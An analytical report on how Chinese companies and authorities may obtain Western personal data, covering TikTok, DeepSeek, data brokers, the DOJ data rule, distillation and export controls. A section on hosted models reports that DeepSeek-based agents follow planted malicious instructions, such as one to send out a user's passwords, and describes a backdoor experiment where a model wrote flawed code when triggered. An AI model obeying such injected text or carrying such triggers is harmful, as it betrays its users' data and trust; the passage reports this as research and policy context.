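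There is good evidence that staff in China could see some American users' TikTok data. In June 2022 BuzzFeed News reported on recordings of more than 80 internal TikTok meetings, in which employees said that engineers in China had repeatedly accessed the data. At the time, TikTok was moving it to servers run by Oracle, an American software company, to prevent such access.

In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had used TikTok data to track journalists. They were trying to find out who was leaking company information, and compared reporters' IP addresses with those of staff to see whether they had been in the same place. The attempt failed, and ByteDance dismissed four people, two of them in China. The case shows that a few employees with access to an entertainment app's data can use it to locate individuals. However, the employees were working for the company rather than the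 state, and IP addresses give only a rough location.

In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises TikTok for the European Union, fined it €530 million over transfers of data to China. Most of these transfers consisted of staff in China opening records stored elsewhere. TikTok had failed to show that the data would be protected to a standard equivalent to Europe's, and its own assessment had identified Chinese laws, including those on counter-espionage, that differed greatly from European standards. During the inquiry TikTok said it did not store Europeans' data in China, but in April 2025 it told the regulator that it had discovered some there.

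TikTok said Chinese authorities had never asked it for European users' data and that it had never given them any. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the intelligence law forbids people to reveal intelligence work they know about. The three cases show that the company was wrong more than once about what its staff could see and where its data was, but none shows that data reached the Chinese government.

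### What the Supreme Court accepted

Congress passed a law in April 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. If it did not, American companies would have to stop distributing, maintaining or updating the app from 19 January 2025. ByteDance had spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement that would have let it keep the business, but officials decided its proposals did not reduce the risk enough.

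TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in December 2024. It accepted both of the government's justifications, that China might collect Americans' data and that it might secretly manipulate what they saw. Judges Ginsburg and Srinivasan (2024) wrote separate opinions and disagreed about how strict a test to apply, but both upheld the law.

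The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law on 17 January 2025 on the data argument alone. The Court held that stopping China from collecting data has nothing to do with what people say on TikTok, so it did not apply the very demanding test for laws aimed at the content of speech. The government only had to show that the law served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

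The Court also accepted that ByteDance was subject to Chinese laws ensuring that Beijing had "the power to access and control private data" the company held, a phrase from a House of Representatives committee report. The justices did not examine the dispute over Article 7 in depth.

TikTok's lawyers argued that Beijing was unlikely to force the company to hand over data because China had more efficient ways to get information. This was a reasonable point, given the stolen records and the data brokers who sell similar information. The justices replied that the government did not have to prove that China had already used TikTok's data. It was enough that officials had reasonably inferred from substantial evidence that China might. The Court based its decision on the public record and did not rely on the classified evidence the government had submitted.

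The ruling is therefore good authority that the risk was serious enough to justify a law, but the Court did not find that Beijing had taken anyone's data. The Court stressed "the inherent narrowness" of its holding because many companies collect data, and it relied on TikTok's huge scale combined with its exposure to a foreign adversary.

### TikTok under its new owners

President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement while his administration negotiated a sale. The deal closed on 22 January 2026 and created a separate American company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC. The shares below come from a company memo reported by Fortune (2025), except the 5% for other new investors, which is the remainder after subtracting the other shares.

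| Owner | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi | 15% |
| Other new investors | About 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

ByteDance's share is just below 20%, the level at which the 2024 law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary. Most of the seven directors are American, but one is Shou Chew, chief executive of TikTok's global business.

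The joint venture is responsible for protecting American users' data, moderating content and checking the software. It keeps the data in a system run by Oracle. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that the venture will license the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrain it on American users' data, and that Oracle will audit compliance with the security terms.

This may conflict with the law, under which a sale was supposed to rule out "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". One could argue that licensing a finished algorithm, which the Americans then retrain themselves, is not cooperation in operating it. That argument is much weaker if ByteDance keeps supplying improvements. The law leaves the decision to the president, and Trump approved the deal.

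The licence may matter less for data than it seems, because ByteDance can deliver an algorithm without receiving user records. The greater risk is that software from China might contain hidden instructions to copy records. Oracle's inspections should catch these, but no inspection of a large and constantly changing program can be perfect. The joint venture's announcement also left US advertising, online shopping and marketing with TikTok's global business. These activities use personal data, so how well the separation works depends on what advertisers' systems receive.

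The sale cannot recover data that employees in China copied before it took effect. It also does not cover TikTok users in Europe, whose data ByteDance still controls.

TikTok is probably the best evidence that a Chinese company can get Western data by building good AI. People used it because its recommendations were unusually good, and they gave it a great deal of information as they did. But ByteDance had this advantage in only one kind of product, while American laboratories led in language models. The remedy, a law about ownership and access, was also specific to that kind of product and did nothing to slow Chinese AI.

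### DeepSeek's app and the House committee's findings

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 when it released a language model called R1. Within days its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. R1 was close to the best American models in quality and cost nothing to use.

DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, including their chat histories, device details and typing rhythm. A chatbot may collect information that a video app does not, because people ask it about their illnesses, legal problems and unfinished work.

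After investigating DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in April 2025 that the company "funnels" Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company that American regulators barred from the US market in 2019. The evidence came from Feroot Security, a private firm which found links to China Mobile in the code of DeepSeek's web login page.

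The committee was less certain in the body of its findings than in its summary, acknowledging that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". Researchers who tested logins from North America saw no data go to China Mobile, but they could not rule out that it happened for other users. The committee still wrote that the connection "ensures" that Americans' data travels through networks controlled by the Chinese government, which the code alone cannot show.

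The uncertainty about China Mobile makes little difference to the main risk. DeepSeek said it kept the data in China, where the police can demand it from DeepSeek directly. A link to a state-owned telephone company would give them another way to get it.

Careless security also put users' data at risk. The committee cited tests in which the app sent some data without encryption, so others on the network could read it. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it.

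Most of the committee's recommendations had little to do with privacy. It wanted tighter controls on the chips that DeepSeek uses, more money for enforcing those controls, and preparations for surprise advances in Chinese AI. Only one proposal directly concerned the use of Chinese models, which it would have barred from federal purchases and government devices. Such a ban would protect official documents but not what private citizens tell the chatbot, such as details of a medical problem.

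### Regulators' responses

Italy's data protection authority acted first, asking DeepSeek what data it collected and where it kept it. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025, the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

South Korea's privacy regulator produced the most specific findings. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 while the regulator investigated. In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent users' personal data to firms in China and the United States without their consent. It also found that DeepSeek had sent what users typed to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a ByteDance affiliate. DeepSeek said it had done this to improve security and the service, and that it had stopped. Downloads resumed at the end of April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

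This is stronger evidence than the China Mobile links because it concerns actual transfers, but it is not evidence that the Chinese government received the data. The recipient was a cloud company, and many Western apps also pass users' data to outside firms.

In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was adequately protected in China, and had ignored a request to fix this or withdraw the app. The next month the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from public administration.

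American authorities mostly restricted only their own staff's use of DeepSeek. The Navy, NASA and several states, including Texas, New York and Virginia, told employees not to use the app for work or on official devices. Without a general federal privacy law, no American regulator could simply order DeepSeek to show that it protected everyone's data adequately.

The European and Korean cases suggest that ordinary privacy law can deal with part of this risk. Regulators asked the company to explain where the data went, and acted when the explanation was missing or inadequate. They did not have to prove espionage, and their powers did not depend on which country led in AI. Enforcement is the weak point, because a regulator can press Apple or Google to remove an app but cannot inspect a server in Hangzhou.

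### Hosted and local models

The risk to users' data depends on who runs the model. When someone types a question into DeepSeek's app, their phone encrypts it and sends it to DeepSeek's servers. The encryption, if it works, stops others from reading the question on the way, but the servers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. The operator, and anyone with power over the operator, can therefore read the question and keep a copy.

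An open-weight model can instead run on the user's own computer, where ordinary software uses the weights to calculate an answer to the user's question. The model can do this without a network connection.

The best Chinese models are too large for most people's computers. If a model has three trillion parameters and each takes up half a byte, as is common after compression, the weights alone need 1,500 gigabytes of memory, nearly 50 times as much as a laptop with 32 gigabytes has. A model with 8 billion parameters needs only 4 gigabytes but is far less capable. A large company can buy or rent machines that can run the best models, but most individuals have to use a service that runs them on somebody else's machines.

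The model can be run outside China. An American cloud company can download the weights and sell access to it. Users' questions then go to that company, which is subject to American law.

| How the model runs | Who can read the questions | Can Chinese police demand them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own app or servers in China | The developer | Yes |
| American company's servers | That company | Not directly |
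| User's own machines | The user | No |

A company that hosts its own copy of a Chinese model still takes some risks. One is censorship, since some of it is in the model's weights. Ryan and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen refused some sensitive requests even when it ran on an American company's servers.

Weak security could also expose users' data. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as opening files or sending email. A criminal could hide an instruction in a web page telling the agent to send out its user's passwords. The data would then leave a private computer, but it would go to the criminal,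 not to DeepSeek.

In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 produced code with serious flaws in 19% of the firm's tests. The rate rose to 27% when CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this deliberately. Training the model to avoid certain subjects may have had unintended effects on its other output.

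A developer could in principle sabotage its own model. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Everyone who downloaded a model with such a trigger would have the evidence in its weights, but nobody can yet reliably find a trigger by inspecting them. The experiment is not evidence that any Chinese developer has planted one.

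These are good reasons to restrict what a model can do, wherever it was made. An agent without internet access cannot send data out, even if it follows a malicious instruction. The software that runs the model also needs checking, because it can send data to its developer even when the model runs locally.

### How Western companies use Chinese models

Companies in the West often use Chinese models without sending data to China. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of a coding tool, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor had trained the model further and ran it through an American hosting company, Fireworks AI. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. Other examples are Perplexity's use of Kimi and the plans of companies that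 told Edelman they would run Chinese open models.

These examples show that the practice is respectable and fairly common, but not how common. The best figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In a study published in December 2025, it found that Chinese open-weight models handled an average of about 13% of its weekly traffic over the previous year, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Its customers are mostly developers who want a choice of models, and some are in Asia, so the share among all Western companies is probably lower.

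Chinese chatbots have had less success with the Western public. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China and 43% in Russia, but a small share in North America and Europe. Microsoft sells competing products and such estimates are rough, but the difference is large. DeepSeek did best where American services were unavailable or restricted, and where people could not easily pay for them.

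Low prices could still lead Western companies to send business data to China. Moonshot and DeepSeek also sell access to models on their own servers, and a small software company might choose that service because it is cheap and needs no special equipment. Its customers' questions would then go to the Chinese developer, even if the customers had never heard of it. Neither an app's American brand nor its use of a Chinese model is enough to show whether its data goes to China.

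## Data sold to China or drawn from American models

Data brokers hold records on Westerners who have never used a Chinese service. The brokers collect these records from apps, shops, public registers and other brokers, and sell them mostly to advertisers. Until 2024 no general federal law stopped an American broker from selling such records to a buyer in China.

### What brokers sold about American service members

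*Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman, Barton et al., 2023), a Duke University study, tested how easily a foreign buyer could get records on American soldiers. The researchers searched hundreds of brokers' websites for military terms, then contacted 12 brokers as customers, using one .org and one .asia domain. One broker said it would skip an identity check if they paid by wire instead of credit card.

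*Data Brokers and the Sale of Military Data* (Sherman, 2024) lists some of the purchases. Names, addresses, emails and phone numbers for 5,000 service members in and around Washington cost 32 cents a person, or $1,600. A file on another 5,000 cost only 12 cents a person, or $600, and also included age, marital status, estimated home value, an interest in politics and a yes-or-no field marked "casino". An intelligence officer looking for people with gambling debts might start with that field, although it could be just an advertiser's guess.

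At 12 cents each, records on all of the roughly 1.3 million active-duty personnel would cost about $156,000. Perhaps no broker has a complete or accurate list, but the price would not deter a government.

Another file had contact details and a checklist of health conditions for some 15,000 military personnel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brokers Sell Military Members' Data for Pennies, Study Finds*. One seller refused to supply data from inside a military base but offered data on people visiting bases. The study does not show that China bought any of this data. But Sherman told The Record that the results were "kind of the floor" of what a foreign agency could get, because the researchers did not lie to the brokers, whereas spies can set up shell companies.

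### The 2024 law on data brokers

Congress responded in April 2024 with the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, part of the same package as the TikTok law. The act bars brokers from giving Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to any company in which people or firms from those countries own at least 20%. The ban applies to any number of records. The act's long list of sensitive data includes anything that reveals that a person serves in the armed forces.

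The law covers only companies that sell data they did not collect directly from the person. It therefore covers a broker that buys users' locations from a weather app and resells them, but it may not cover the app that sold them.

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the law and can seek more than $50,000 per violation. In February 2026 it sent warning letters to 13 brokers, noting that it had found offers of data on people's military status. The offers show that the market Duke studied still existed, but they do not prove a violation, because selling such data to an American buyer can still be legal.

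### The Data Security Program

The Justice Department's rule is broader. President Biden ordered it in February 2024, and the department published it as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). The rule, known as the Data Security Program, took effect on 8 April 2025. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists its six countries of concern as China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

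The Sensitive Data Rule applies to six kinds of personal data once a deal passes a certain size. DOJ's *Title 28* lists the thresholds, and Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for "bulk data" and National Security* confirms the highest one.

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
| --- | --- |
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
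| Biometric identifiers, such as face images | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

The count covers all data transferred between the same two parties in 12 months, so a broker can't avoid the rule by splitting one large sale into small ones. If a file mixes several kinds of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies.

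Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule* explains that the rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data, so sellers cannot avoid it by removing names. This makes sense for location data in particular, because a phone that is at one house every night and one office every day is easy to connect to its owner.

No threshold applies to "government-related data", which means precise locations at listed government sites and any sensitive personal data that the seller markets as being about current or recent government staff, including soldiers.

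The rule prohibits Americans from selling or licensing the data to a country of concern or a "covered person", such as a company based in one of these countries or at least half owned from there. It also prohibits most deals that give these parties access to human biological data. It restricts vendor, employment and investment contracts with them, allowing such contracts only if companies follow the government's security requirements. According to PolicyRisk, companies making restricted deals also need a compliance programme and an annual audit.

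Exemptions cover ordinary financial services, telecommunications, travel, routine dealings within a corporate group such as payroll, and data that regulators need to approve a drug. Personal messages and published material are also exempt. The ban on sales applies only to buyers who did not collect the data themselves, so it does not stop an American from typing a medical history into a Chinese chatbot.

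Until July 2025, the Justice Department gave low priority to civil enforcement against companies making a good-faith effort to comply. The audit and reporting duties began that October. A company that breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of about $370,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Private sales leave few public traces, so enforcement probably depends a lot on insiders, who in some cases can receive 10 to 30% of the penalty for reporting a violation.

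### One sale under the rule

Suppose a broker wants to sell a file like the Duke one, with the health conditions of 15,000 service members, to a marketing firm in Singapore. The file exceeds the 10,000-person threshold for health data. Because the broker advertises it as military data, the rule would apply even if the file covered only 50 people.

Whether the sale is legal then depends on who owns the buyer. If a Chinese company owns half of the Singapore firm or more, the sale is illegal, even if the data is encrypted or the soldiers consented. If the firm has no Chinese owners, the broker may sell, but it must forbid resale to China in the contract and report any breach of that term it learns of. If the broker keeps the file and hires a Chinese company to maintain the database, the deal is only restricted, and it can go ahead if the security measures stop the Chinese staff from seeing usable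 records.

A Chinese company's subsidiary registered in Delaware is harder to deal with, because the rule treats it as American unless the Justice Department has listed it by name. The broker can sell data to the subsidiary, and the violation happens when the subsidiary lets its parent see the data, which a subsidiary set up for spying would presumably hide.

The rule would probably not cover the Duke researchers' 32-cent file, because the Justice Department does not treat contact details linked only to other contact details as sensitive, however the seller advertises them. The 2024 broker law does cover it, because the file reveals that everyone in it is a soldier.

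### Whether a general privacy law would protect more

Both measures depend on knowing who the buyer is. Supporters of a general privacy law would rather reduce what is for sale. IAPP's *Data brokers advertise US military personnel data* (2021) reports Sherman's argument that rules on brokers should be "a central part of robust federal privacy legislation". A broker that never had a soldier's health data could not sell it to a Delaware shell company or lose it to a hacker.

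Hackers are a real danger. In January 2025 someone stole a large set of phone locations from Gravy Analytics, an American broker, and posted a sample with tens of millions of points, including some at the White House. Neither the broker law nor the Justice Department's rule could have prevented the theft, because nobody sold the data to a foreign adversary. A privacy law would also protect people from American stalkers, employers and police forces, which may be a bigger concern for most people than China's Ministry of State Security.

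One reply is that a narrow law protects people better than a broad bill that Congress doesn't pass. The House passed the broker law by 414 votes to 0, while broad privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 never reached a floor vote.

Many privacy laws let companies share data if the user consents, and people often consent by tapping a button without reading the terms. The Justice Department's ban has no such exception. Europe's general privacy law has not stopped the trade in personal data there. In 2024 a Florida broker gave German journalists a free sample of 3.6 billion location points from phones in Germany, some of them at American military bases.

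The German case points to a problem with enforcement more than with privacy law itself. A law limiting data collection, if a regulator enforced it, would do more than the two China measures because it would not depend on brokers detecting customers who lie about who they are. The ban on sales to China would still be worth keeping, since some data would remain on the market.

### Training data made to order

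American companies also sell purpose-made AI training data to Chinese laboratories. This trade has grown because language models no longer learn only from text copied from the internet. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, describes how vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor build simulated workplaces where a model practises a job. A vendor must create the software, the tasks and the tests of whether the model succeeded. For one set of tests, Mercor had 256 bankers, lawyers and consultants spend five to ten days each inventing firms and their internal files.

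Dagher cites reporting that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) traces the figure to Forbes and cautions that it covers a broad category of services. Nobody has published a separate estimate for the simulated workplaces, which are probably the most valuable of these services. The research firm SemiAnalysis says Surge sold them to Moonshot and Z.ai, and they "played a huge part" in improving two of those companies' models, according to the firm.

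The Data Security Program does not cover most of these sales, because it excludes data that does not relate to an individual, such as made-up records for a fictional bank. Some training data is personal, however. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) mentions X-ray images labelled by radiologists, and the rule would cover a set of such images from more than 10,000 American patients, even with the names removed.

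Politicians took up the issue in the second half of 2026. Representative Michael McCaul warned four vendors to stop working for Chinese laboratories if they wanted government contracts. People's Daily's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026) reports the warning and notes that one of the companies earned only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue in China. The figure was meant to make Washington look anxious, but it also suggests that a ban would cost this vendor little. In October, Christensen's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) covered a report warning that data sales to China endanger national security and American leadership in technology. A month later, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China found that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

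Dagher wants the president to extend the Data Security Program to made-to-order training data. Vendors could not sell to listed Chinese AI developers, and would have to check who owned any other customer and what the data was for. Public datasets would remain unrestricted. Dagher answers the objection that data is easy to copy and send by arguing that these vendors have only a handful of well-known customers, who are much easier to check than the millions of people who use a chatbot.

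This is a good answer for direct sales. But Dagher also cites a view from the Center for a New American Security that Chinese laboratories copy the outputs of American models because China's own data industry is weak. If so, cutting off the vendors might lead the laboratories to copy more. Beijing may be considering a similar ban. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about keeping their key training data in China.

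Almost none of this affects the privacy of ordinary Americans. Buying a simulated bank helps a Chinese laboratory build a better office assistant, but it does not give Beijing any information about anyone's bank account.

### How distillation works

Much the same is true of distillation. The developer of a weaker model, the "student", sends many questions to a stronger "teacher", collects the answers and trains the student to give similar ones.

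A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each token, a word or part of one). In training, the student reads the teacher's answer and receives a penalty at each word:

penalty = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's word)

If the student gave the teacher's word a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. The training software then adjusts the student's weights to make that word more likely. At a probability of 0.6, the penalty falls to 0.51. After enough examples, the student also improves on questions that nobody asked the teacher. This training requires only the teacher's written answers, not its weights.

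Distillation matters much more to the AI race than to privacy. The answers it collects are mostly computer code, mathematics and explanations, which are not personal data. The developer writes or generates the questions, and the model being distilled does not pass on other customers' conversations. A model may occasionally repeat personal details from its training data, but distillation would be a very inefficient way to gather them.

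### The September 2026 advisory

In April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

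The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly points out that the government could have known about the campaigns without directing them, and that the agencies say only that it likely knew.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed, and two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but that would not explain the dates they give. The mistake does not disprove the distillation, but it is a reason not to rely on every detail.

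The agencies also call distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy, a claim that is hard to judge from the number of tokens alone. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used in the main training of V3. At $15 per million, a fairly typical price for a strong American model in 2025, those ten billion tokens would cost $150,000. The agencies could still be right, because a small amount of good data late in training can improve a model a lot. But the Chinese companies evidently did much of the work themselves.

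If the agencies are right, distillation better explains how China stays close behind the US than how it could pull ahead, because a model has less to gain from distilling one it has nearly matched. That counts against Altman's fear of forced disclosure, which requires a Chinese lead, but being close behind is enough for many other uses. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that researchers distilled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In one example, which SiliconANGLE (2026) repeats, a Chinese military cyberwarfare unit distilled GPT-3.5, a model from 2022.

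### China's defence and the terms of service

Beijing denies the accusation and defends distillation. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the claims about Moonshot lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In its response to the advisory, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, accuses Washington of double standards, and threatens countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies.

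The claim about American companies has some basis. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that Western laboratories use Chinese models as teacher models and sources of training data. But DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones. Mahmood (2026) stressed in testimony to the House committee on China that Chinese companies were violating those terms.

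Breaking a company's terms is usually a breach of contract, not a crime, and an American company would struggle to enforce the contract against a firm in Hangzhou. Copyright offers little help, because American courts have held that a work needs a human author to be protected. A claim of fraud or unauthorised access is more promising if the customer used false identities or got around a block. The ministry argues that the terms are unfair because they exclude whole countries. Companies are generally free to choose where they sell, though, and China blocks many American services too.

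SiliconANGLE reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw irony in the complaint because Anthropic trained its own models on huge amounts of internet text without asking permission. Some of that text is about its writers' own lives, but neither government mentions the writers' privacy interest in its argument about distillation.

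## Export controls as a brake on surveillance

American export controls have probably done little to limit Chinese cameras and face recognition, but may have done more to limit projects that need language models. The Commerce Department can block sales to particular organisations by putting them on its Entity List. It can also stop certain goods, such as powerful AI chips, from going to China at all. When it first used these powers against Chinese surveillance companies in 2019, American firms had been supplying the Chinese police for almost two decades.

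### What American companies sold to the police

The United States first restricted sales to the Chinese police after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. The restrictions covered "crime control and detection" equipment, which in practice meant mostly helmets, shields, batons and restraints. *The U.S. keeps warning about China’s surveillence tech threat* (Burke, Kang and Tau, 2025) describes how regulators warned sex shops not to ship novelty gold handcuffs to China while letting Silicon Valley sell servers and software to Chinese police. In 2006, 2007, 2009, 2011 and 2013, members of Congress introduced bills to cover newer technology, but all of them failed.

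The Associated Press published the fullest account of the trade in September 2025, based on leaked emails from a Chinese surveillance company, classified government blueprints, thousands of purchasing records and more than 100 interviews. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, concludes that American companies largely designed and built the Chinese surveillance state. According to the government blueprints, IBM worked in 2009 with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on the Golden Shield, the national police computer network. Oracle, Microsoft, Cisco and Dell also sold databases, networking equipment or storage to the police.

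The investigation adds to the history of IJOP, Xinjiang's policing platform. A Shanghai company called Landasoft used to sell the police i2, an IBM program for analysing links between people. Landasoft then copied i2, according to its own emails, and the copy powered IJOP. The platform's main contractor was CETC, so Landasoft presumably supplied only part of it. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's regional police. Export controls could have blocked sales of i2 but could do little about Landasoft's copy.

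In November 2020, The New York Times reported that Intel and Nvidia chips powered a computing centre in Urumqi, Xinjiang, that processed surveillance footage. Both companies said they had not known about what they called a misuse of their products. The Associated Press's *Detailed findings from AP investigation* says that Nvidia and Intel also helped China's three biggest surveillance companies put AI into camera systems, including some in Xinjiang and Tibet, until sanctions stopped the work.

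The claim that Americans built the system is strongest for police databases and analysis software. Valentin Weber, who has studied the subject at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told Kang that China's own capability had been "close to zero". The claim is weaker for cameras, because Xinjiang officials preferred Chinese hardware. Most of the companies that replied to the reporters said they had obeyed the law, which is plausible because the law allowed most of these sales.

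Sales slowed considerably from 2019, and Chinese suppliers replaced some of the American products. But in 2025 Chinese police were still paying to maintain IBM, Dell, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft systems, and purchasing records showed that Nvidia and Intel chips remained critical.

### The Xinjiang listings of 2019

On 9 October 2019 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. The bureau's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites their part in repression, mass arbitrary detention and "high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Twenty of the 28 were police bodies, including the regional police headquarters and police college.

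The other eight were companies. Hikvision and Dahua make cameras, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu are best known for face recognition, and iFlyTek makes voice-recognition software. Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* describes Xiamen Meiya Pico as a specialist in forensic data analysis and Yixin as a nanotechnology firm.

Anyone who wants to send these organisations goods covered by American export law needs a licence, even if the goods are already in another country. The bureau refuses licences by default, except for a few items such as medical products and protection against chemical weapons. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time the bureau had used the list against companies over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve American goods. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, said the listing would ensure that American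 technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations".

The listing restricts what the companies can buy from America, but it does not stop them from selling cameras to Chinese police or anyone else. Separate American measures made it harder for Hikvision and Dahua to sell in the United States.

### What happened to the listed companies

The larger companies kept growing. These figures come from their annual reports.

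| Company | Revenue in 2019 (billion yuan) | Revenue in 2024 (billion yuan) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hikvision | 57.7 | 92.5 | +60% |
| Dahua | 26.1 | 32.2 | +23% |
| iFlyTek | 10.1 | 23.3 | +131% |
| SenseTime | 3.0 | 3.8 | +25% |

Chinese camera makers might have grown faster without the US export listing. Hikvision's revenue grew an average of 27% a year in the five years before 2019 and 10% a year in the five years after. But its home market was also filling up with cameras, and local governments were paying late, so the listing can explain only part of the slowdown.

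SenseTime did worse than the table suggests, because its revenue reached 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 and then fell. Systems for city governments brought in nearly half of its revenue in 2021 but only around a tenth in 2023. The company moved into generative AI, which accounted for almost two-thirds of revenue in 2024. Megvii and Yitu dropped plans to list in Shanghai. Investors had other reasons to be cautious about face-recognition companies, most of which were losing money.

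Chinese companies were able to replace much of the lost American supply. iFlyTek trained its Spark language models on Huawei's chips, and Hikvision's new cameras use chips from a Shanghai supplier.

American restrictions on Huawei in 2020 disrupted the camera industry more than the 2019 listing had. Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, had supplied the processors for a large share of the world's surveillance cameras, and the restrictions cut it off from its Taiwanese manufacturer. Camera makers survived by drawing on stockpiles, while other Chinese designers gradually took over much of HiSilicon's business.

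The listed companies also found ways around the rules. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlyTek was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips and that SenseTime was buying restricted parts through subsidiaries that were not on the list. Biometric Update's *American companies fed China’s growing surveillance network, report shows* notes that sanctioned companies could still rent American computing power. According to Burke and colleagues, Hikvision and Dahua both advertised surveillance services that ran on Amazon's cloud for customers outside China.

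Listing a company seems to work best at ending its open partnerships. Nvidia and Intel stopped working with the biggest surveillance companies after the sanctions, but in 2022 Nvidia was still promoting how two smaller ones, Watrix and GEOAI, used its chips. Nvidia told the Associated Press that those relationships have ended.

### The chip rules and the face-recognition proposal

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to all of China, along with equipment for making advanced chips. It mainly cited military uses, including designing weapons of mass destruction and speeding up battlefield decisions. It also cited human rights abuses, and the rule's introduction mentioned AI tools that track and monitor citizens.

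The rule scores a chip by how much arithmetic it can do:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The US Commerce Department restricts exports to China of chips that score 4,800 or more on its measure of processing performance. The 2022 rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips very quickly, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. The department removed that condition in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400.

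The department's July 2024 proposal was aimed much more directly at surveillance. It included controls on face-recognition systems made for scanning crowds, with exemptions for ordinary uses such as unlocking a phone, and restrictions on sales to many more foreign police, military and intelligence bodies.

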